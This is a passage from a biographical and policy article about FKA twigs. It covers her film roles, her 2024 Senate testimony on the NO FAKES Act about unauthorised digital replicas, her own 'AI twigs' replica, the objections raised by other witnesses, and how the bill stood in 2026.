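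### Film roles

Twigs plays Shy Girl in *Honey Boy* (2019), which Alma Har'el directed from Shia LaBeouf's script about his years as a child actor. Shy Girl lives at the same motel as the young actor, Otis, and is kind to him. Critics liked the film.

FKA twigs had a much bigger part in *The Crow*, Rupert Sanders's new version of James O'Barr's comic. She plays Shelly, who dies with her lover, Eric (Bill Skarsgård), before he returns from the dead to avenge them. The film came out in August 2024, four months after the Senate hearing, to mostly bad reviews and poor ticket sales. Brandon Lee, who played Eric in the 1994 film of the comic, died after an accident on set, and the film-makers completed some of his scenes by digitally putting his face on a double.

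In Lotfy Nathan's *The Carpenter's Son* (2025), a horror film about the childhood of Jesus, twigs plays the mother and Nicolas Cage the carpenter. Noah Jupe, who had played the young Otis in *Honey Boy*, plays their son. Reviews were mixed at best. In April 2026, twigs had a supporting part in *Mother Mary*, David Lowery's thriller starring Anne Hathaway as a pop star. Twigs also wrote some of the character's songs for the soundtrack.

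Her first lead role is Josephine Baker, whom she had cited two years earlier when defending the Calvin Klein poster. Baker was born in St Louis in 1906, became famous in 1920s Paris for dancing in revealing costumes, and later worked for the French Resistance and the American civil rights movement. Stereogum's *FKA twigs To Star In Josephine Baker Biopic* (2026) reported the casting in May. Maïmouna Doucouré, who made *Cuties* (2020), is directing the film. The French company Studiocanal is financing it and planned to start shooting in autumn 2026.

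TheWrap's *FKA Twigs to Play Josephine Baker in Biopic Directed by Maïmouna Doucouré* reports that Doucouré wanted to explore Baker's "contradictions, her wounds and her immense courage". Twigs said she could not wait to "embody" Baker, according to REVOLT. Embodying Baker in this sense means interpreting her openly. Twigs will have to decide how Baker held her head between dances or spoke to people she disliked, and some of those decisions will be guesses. The audience will see twigs making them, and anyone who thinks she has got Baker wrong can compare her performance with Lynn Whitfield's in the 1991 television film or with Baker's own films.

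Such a performance differs from a digital replica of its subject because the actor is visibly present, and twigs has objected to the use of AI replicas in biographical films. Baker died in 1975 and cannot approve her portrait as twigs approved her own, so the decision has passed to her heirs. This is the first major film project about Baker's life to have her estate's official approval, REVOLT reports, and her surviving sons support it.

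## The Senate testimony of April 2024

Twigs told a Senate hearing in Washington on 30 April 2024 that she objected to AI replicas in biographical films. The hearing was about the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on unauthorised digital replicas. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who chaired the hearing, and three other senators had released it as a discussion draft the previous October to get comments before introducing a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *The NO FAKES Act* (2024), lists six witnesses, of whom twigs was the only professional performer.

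### How she came to testify

The official record does not make clear who invited her, though her record company was probably involved. Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, sat next to her and testified just before she did. Kyncl's *Written Remarks for the Record* (2024) calls her a "Warner recording artist". The RIAA, the trade body for American record labels, named them both in the headline of its press release, *Singer-Actor FKA twigs & Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl Advocate* (2024). According to Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Coons gave his own reason for having her there, introducing her as an artist who had used AI to help her create and had personal experience of unauthorised deepfakes.

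FKA twigs told the senators that 85 of her unreleased songs, all real recordings, had leaked online at some point in the six months before the hearing. They were more or less all her experiments for the next album, and she compared the leak to having her whole notepad put out to the world before it was ready. She rang her label, the label sent notices to the platforms, and the songs disappeared. This process is known in US copyright law as *notice and takedown*. A rights holder tells a website where the infringing material is, and the website avoids liability by promptly removing it.

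She had also found songs online that she had never recorded, featuring a copy of her voice alongside other artists. She did not name the songs or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how widely they spread. It upset her that a stranger could change her lyrics, pair her with someone she would never work with, or spoil the surprise of a collaboration she was planning.

Her label had a much weaker legal claim over these songs. The copyright in a recording covers that recording, not the sound of the singer's voice, so a new song in a copied voice does not infringe it. Labels have still sometimes had such songs removed. Universal sent takedown notices in 2023 over a track with imitation vocals by Drake and the Weeknd, according to Music Business Worldwide's *FKA Twigs voices support for NO FAKES Act in prepared remarks*.

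### AI twigs

By the time of the hearing, twigs had spent about a year making a digital replica of herself, which she called AI twigs. Her written statement described it as trained in her personality and able to speak many languages in her exact tone of voice. When Coons asked about it, she said she had tried French, Korean and Japanese. She wanted to explain her next album to fans abroad in the nuances of their own languages. She also hoped to save time on promotion, which takes a lot of one-liners, by having the replica deliver those that didn't "require my heart". A system like this would normally combine a language model, which composes the words, with a voice clone, which speaks them. She did not describe the technology behind hers or name anyone who had helped her build it.

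FKA twigs's written statement said that AI twigs would "handle my online social media interactions" later in 2024 while she worked on her art in the studio. She left that sentence out when she spoke. She added that she was "not against AI", and that she controlled the replica and could grant or refuse consent. Music Business Worldwide reported the plan from the written text before she testified, noting that she had 2.4 million followers on Instagram, and Mouriquand's *FKA Twigs develops deepfake 'AI Twigs' to interact with fans* repeated it afterwards. Neither article shows that AI twigs was released.

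Having a replica say twigs's own lines in Korean is not very different from dubbing. But a replica that answers fans on Instagram while she is in the studio would write sentences she has never seen and send them in her name. No senator asked whether she would tell fans if the words were hers or the replica's. The question would have been fair, since she told the hearing that deepfakes would leave fans unable to trust artists they had invested years in.

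### Her argument and her requests

Twigs argued that a performer's likeness is both who she is and how she earns a living, so a copy can harm both. Kyncl explained that on a streaming service, plays of a fake twigs song leave less money for her real ones. Twigs spoke more about reputation. If a replica of her says something offensive, people may believe she said it, and she pointed out that newspapers put the scandal on the front page and print the correction very small.

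AI twigs and the imitation songs both copy her voice, perhaps with much the same software, but she consented only to AI twigs, which she controls. Requiring consent is stricter than banning deception. She told Coons that her "spirit", her artistry and her brand were not for anyone else to use in a commercial sense, a cultural sense "or even just for a laugh". Taken literally, that would stop a comedian from using a clone of her voice in a sketch, a use the draft bill allowed as parody.

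She then argued that new technology exploits artists first and the more vulnerable public soon after, so by protecting artists now Congress would be protecting "a five-year-old child in the future". She gave no historical examples, and other witnesses' stories suggest that the public was already suffering. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had seen a fake video of himself urging members to reject a contract he had negotiated. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor, was standing next to her father at Thanksgiving when he got a call from someone who sounded just like her brother and wanted money to get out of jail. These stories make the problem look more urgent than twigs suggested, but they also weaken her claim that protecting artists would protect the public, because a law that helps singers sue over fake songs will do little to deter telephone fraud.

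After the hearing Senator Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, sent her written questions. Her replies, in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)*, turn the argument into specific requests:

- Platforms should take down unauthorised deepfakes immediately, and irresponsible ones should face legal consequences.
- Artists should be free to license their voice and likeness, but only for limited periods.
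- Protection should continue for ever after the artist's death.
- A federal law should apply across the country and leave states free to add protections of their own.

She also thought it reasonable for the draft to require artists to have a lawyer before signing a licence. She wanted few other restrictions, because a right is worth little if nobody can sell it.

Barnett's replies repeat two phrases from the testimony of Warner's Kyncl, who had said at the hearing that artists were competing with themselves "for revenue on streaming platforms" and that "creativity over time will be stifled". She or whoever helped her draft the replies probably had his testimony to hand. She and Kyncl disagreed about contracts, however. He told Tillis that artists should be free to license the new right or transfer it outright. Barnett, who did not own any of her masters, wanted to rule out perpetual licences.

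### The objections

Senator Mazie Hirono asked the six witnesses whether any of them thought Congress didn't need to act, and none said yes. The RIAA called this "a watershed moment", but the witnesses agreed less than that suggests, because three of them had serious complaints about the draft.

Ben Sheffner spoke for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios. He worried about films based on real people and events, which by his count made up about half of the best picture nominees of the previous five years. His example was *Forrest Gump* (1994), in which Tom Hanks's character talks to Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The film-makers used the digital tools of the time and did not need consent from the presidents' heirs. If the law had required consent, Sheffner said, the heirs could have censored any portrayal they disliked.

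Most US states recognise a *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice, chiefly in advertisements and on merchandise. Sheffner thought the NO FAKES Act would create something new, because it would also cover films, television and songs, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. He asked the senators to check first whether existing laws against fraud and defamation dealt with the harm.

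Twigs returned to his point near the end of the hearing. If an actor plays her in a film about her life, she said, the audience knows to take the story "with a pinch of salt". But a film that used her exact face and voice would look like her own account, even though a team of Hollywood writers had made it more tragic or more fantastical. She compared this to passing off a biography as an autobiography. In her written answers, she accepted that a studio could make the film with an actor, and said that her refusal of a replica would censor nobody because the studio could still tell the story.

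Twigs makes a better argument in her written answers than the one about confusion. A studio could avoid confusion by saying in the opening titles that she had nothing to do with the film, and few people can have left *Forrest Gump* believing that Kennedy had met Forrest. She wrote that she was afraid a studio could use AI to put her body "in places I never was", and especially that it could show young women in intimate scenes. An announcement would not prevent that harm, because it does not depend on what the audience believes. Her rule would still limit film-makers, since *Forrest Gump* would have been a different and probably less funny film with an actor as Kennedy.

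Twigs and Sheffner were closer to agreement on the imitation songs. He accepted that Congress could protect living performers from replicas that replace their performances, as a fake twigs song does. They disagreed completely about protection after death. Sheffner said the law's purpose was to protect performers' jobs, and that this purpose ended when they died. Twigs wanted everything she had made to go to her family and to an estate with clear instructions.

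Ramsey, who teaches at the University of San Diego, supported a law but thought this draft violated the First Amendment. When Congress restricts speech because of its content, it generally must show that the law serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. A ban on deceptive replicas would meet that test, but the draft also covered replicas that mislead nobody. She called it "overbroad and vague". She proposed separate rules for impersonation, for sexual deepfakes and for replicas that replace a performance, each with its own exceptions. She also wanted people to be able to contest a takedown, because the complaint might be malicious or the video might be news or parody.

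Twigs never answered this objection directly. She wrote that, as she understood it, no court had ever read the First Amendment as a licence to put words in other people's mouths, but that argument does not address replicas that fool nobody. Her demand for immediate removal would also leave platforms little time to check whether a complaint was honest. Ramsey did agree with twigs about contracts. Ramsey worried that young artists would sign away their identities for decades, and suggested limiting licences to between one and five years.

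Graham Davies represented the leading music streaming services, which did not want to be liable for other people's fakes. He said that a streaming service is the last link in a long chain, and that only the person who made a track and the label that delivered it know whether it is legitimate. He wanted the law to target those who create and first release a fake, and said the services already took such material down quickly.

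Twigs answered this with the example of her own leak. She believed the platforms removed the 85 songs because they faced legal liability if they didn't, and she was not sure they would have done so otherwise. That is plausible, but the leak was an easy case because her label could say with certainty that the recordings were hers and that nobody had permission to post them. A fake song is harder to judge because the service has to decide whether the voice is a copy of hers and whether she agreed to it. If she ever releases songs or messages by AI twigs, authorised and unauthorised copies may sound the same.

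### What became of the NO FAKES Act

Coons hoped to introduce the bill the following month. The law firm Manatt counts four versions in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*: the 2023 draft and bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The sponsors announced the latest on 20 May 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). YouTube, TikTok and more than 16,000 people who signed a SAG-AFTRA letter supported it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material as a precaution. Trendacosta, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in *Tell Congress*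 (2026) and called the bill "another layer of internet censorship".

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Her fellow Republican Ted Cruz objected, so the proposal was still not law three years after its first draft. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now questioned whether it might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports.

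The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the committee sent to the full Senate, would give everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It would fill the gap that trademark law leaves, because a disclaimer on the cover would not be a defence.

The bill largely meets her request on takedowns. A platform that receives a valid notice must remove the replica as soon as is practically feasible, and sites that host users' uploads must also remove identical copies posted later. A platform that makes no good-faith effort could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill also gives Ramsey and Davies some of what they wanted, because a platform that hosts users' uploads is not liable until it receives a notice, unless it deliberately avoids one. Whoever posted the material can contest its removal, but only with a sworn statement and a signature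 witnessed in person by a notary.

Twigs would also get her time limit on licences. A living adult could license the right for no more than ten years at a time, and the contract would have to describe the intended uses in reasonable detail. Nobody could transfer the right entirely during their lifetime, although Kyncl had wanted to allow this. However, the limit would not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas, and a film or song made under a licence could stay in use after the licence expires, if its terms allow. The requirement to have a lawyer, which twigs thought reasonable, has been dropped.

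She asked for permanent protection after death. The bill offers ten years, which her heirs could renew five years at a time, up to a total of seventy. To renew, they would have to show that her voice or likeness was still in public use, but having her records on sale would be enough. Her estate could therefore probably keep the right for the full seventy years if it filed the renewal forms.

The bill mostly does not meet her request about the states. It would override state laws on replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, except for laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and statutes specifically about sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee could keep its 2024 voice and likeness law, but the bill would override a similar law if another state passed one now.

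The exemption for biographical films, which worried her most in her written answers, remains. A studio could use a replica of twigs in a film about her life, and even fictionalise some of it, as long as the film did not create the false impression that she had taken part. The exemption would not cover sexually explicit scenes or, in most cases, a soundtrack on which the replica sings. These limits address her complaint about fake autobiographies and some of her fear about intimate scenes, but she still could not require the studio to cast an actor instead.

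The bill also does not protect everything she told the senators was part of her. It covers a voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify as a particular person's, so an AI figure with someone else's face could probably copy the way she moves without breaking the law.
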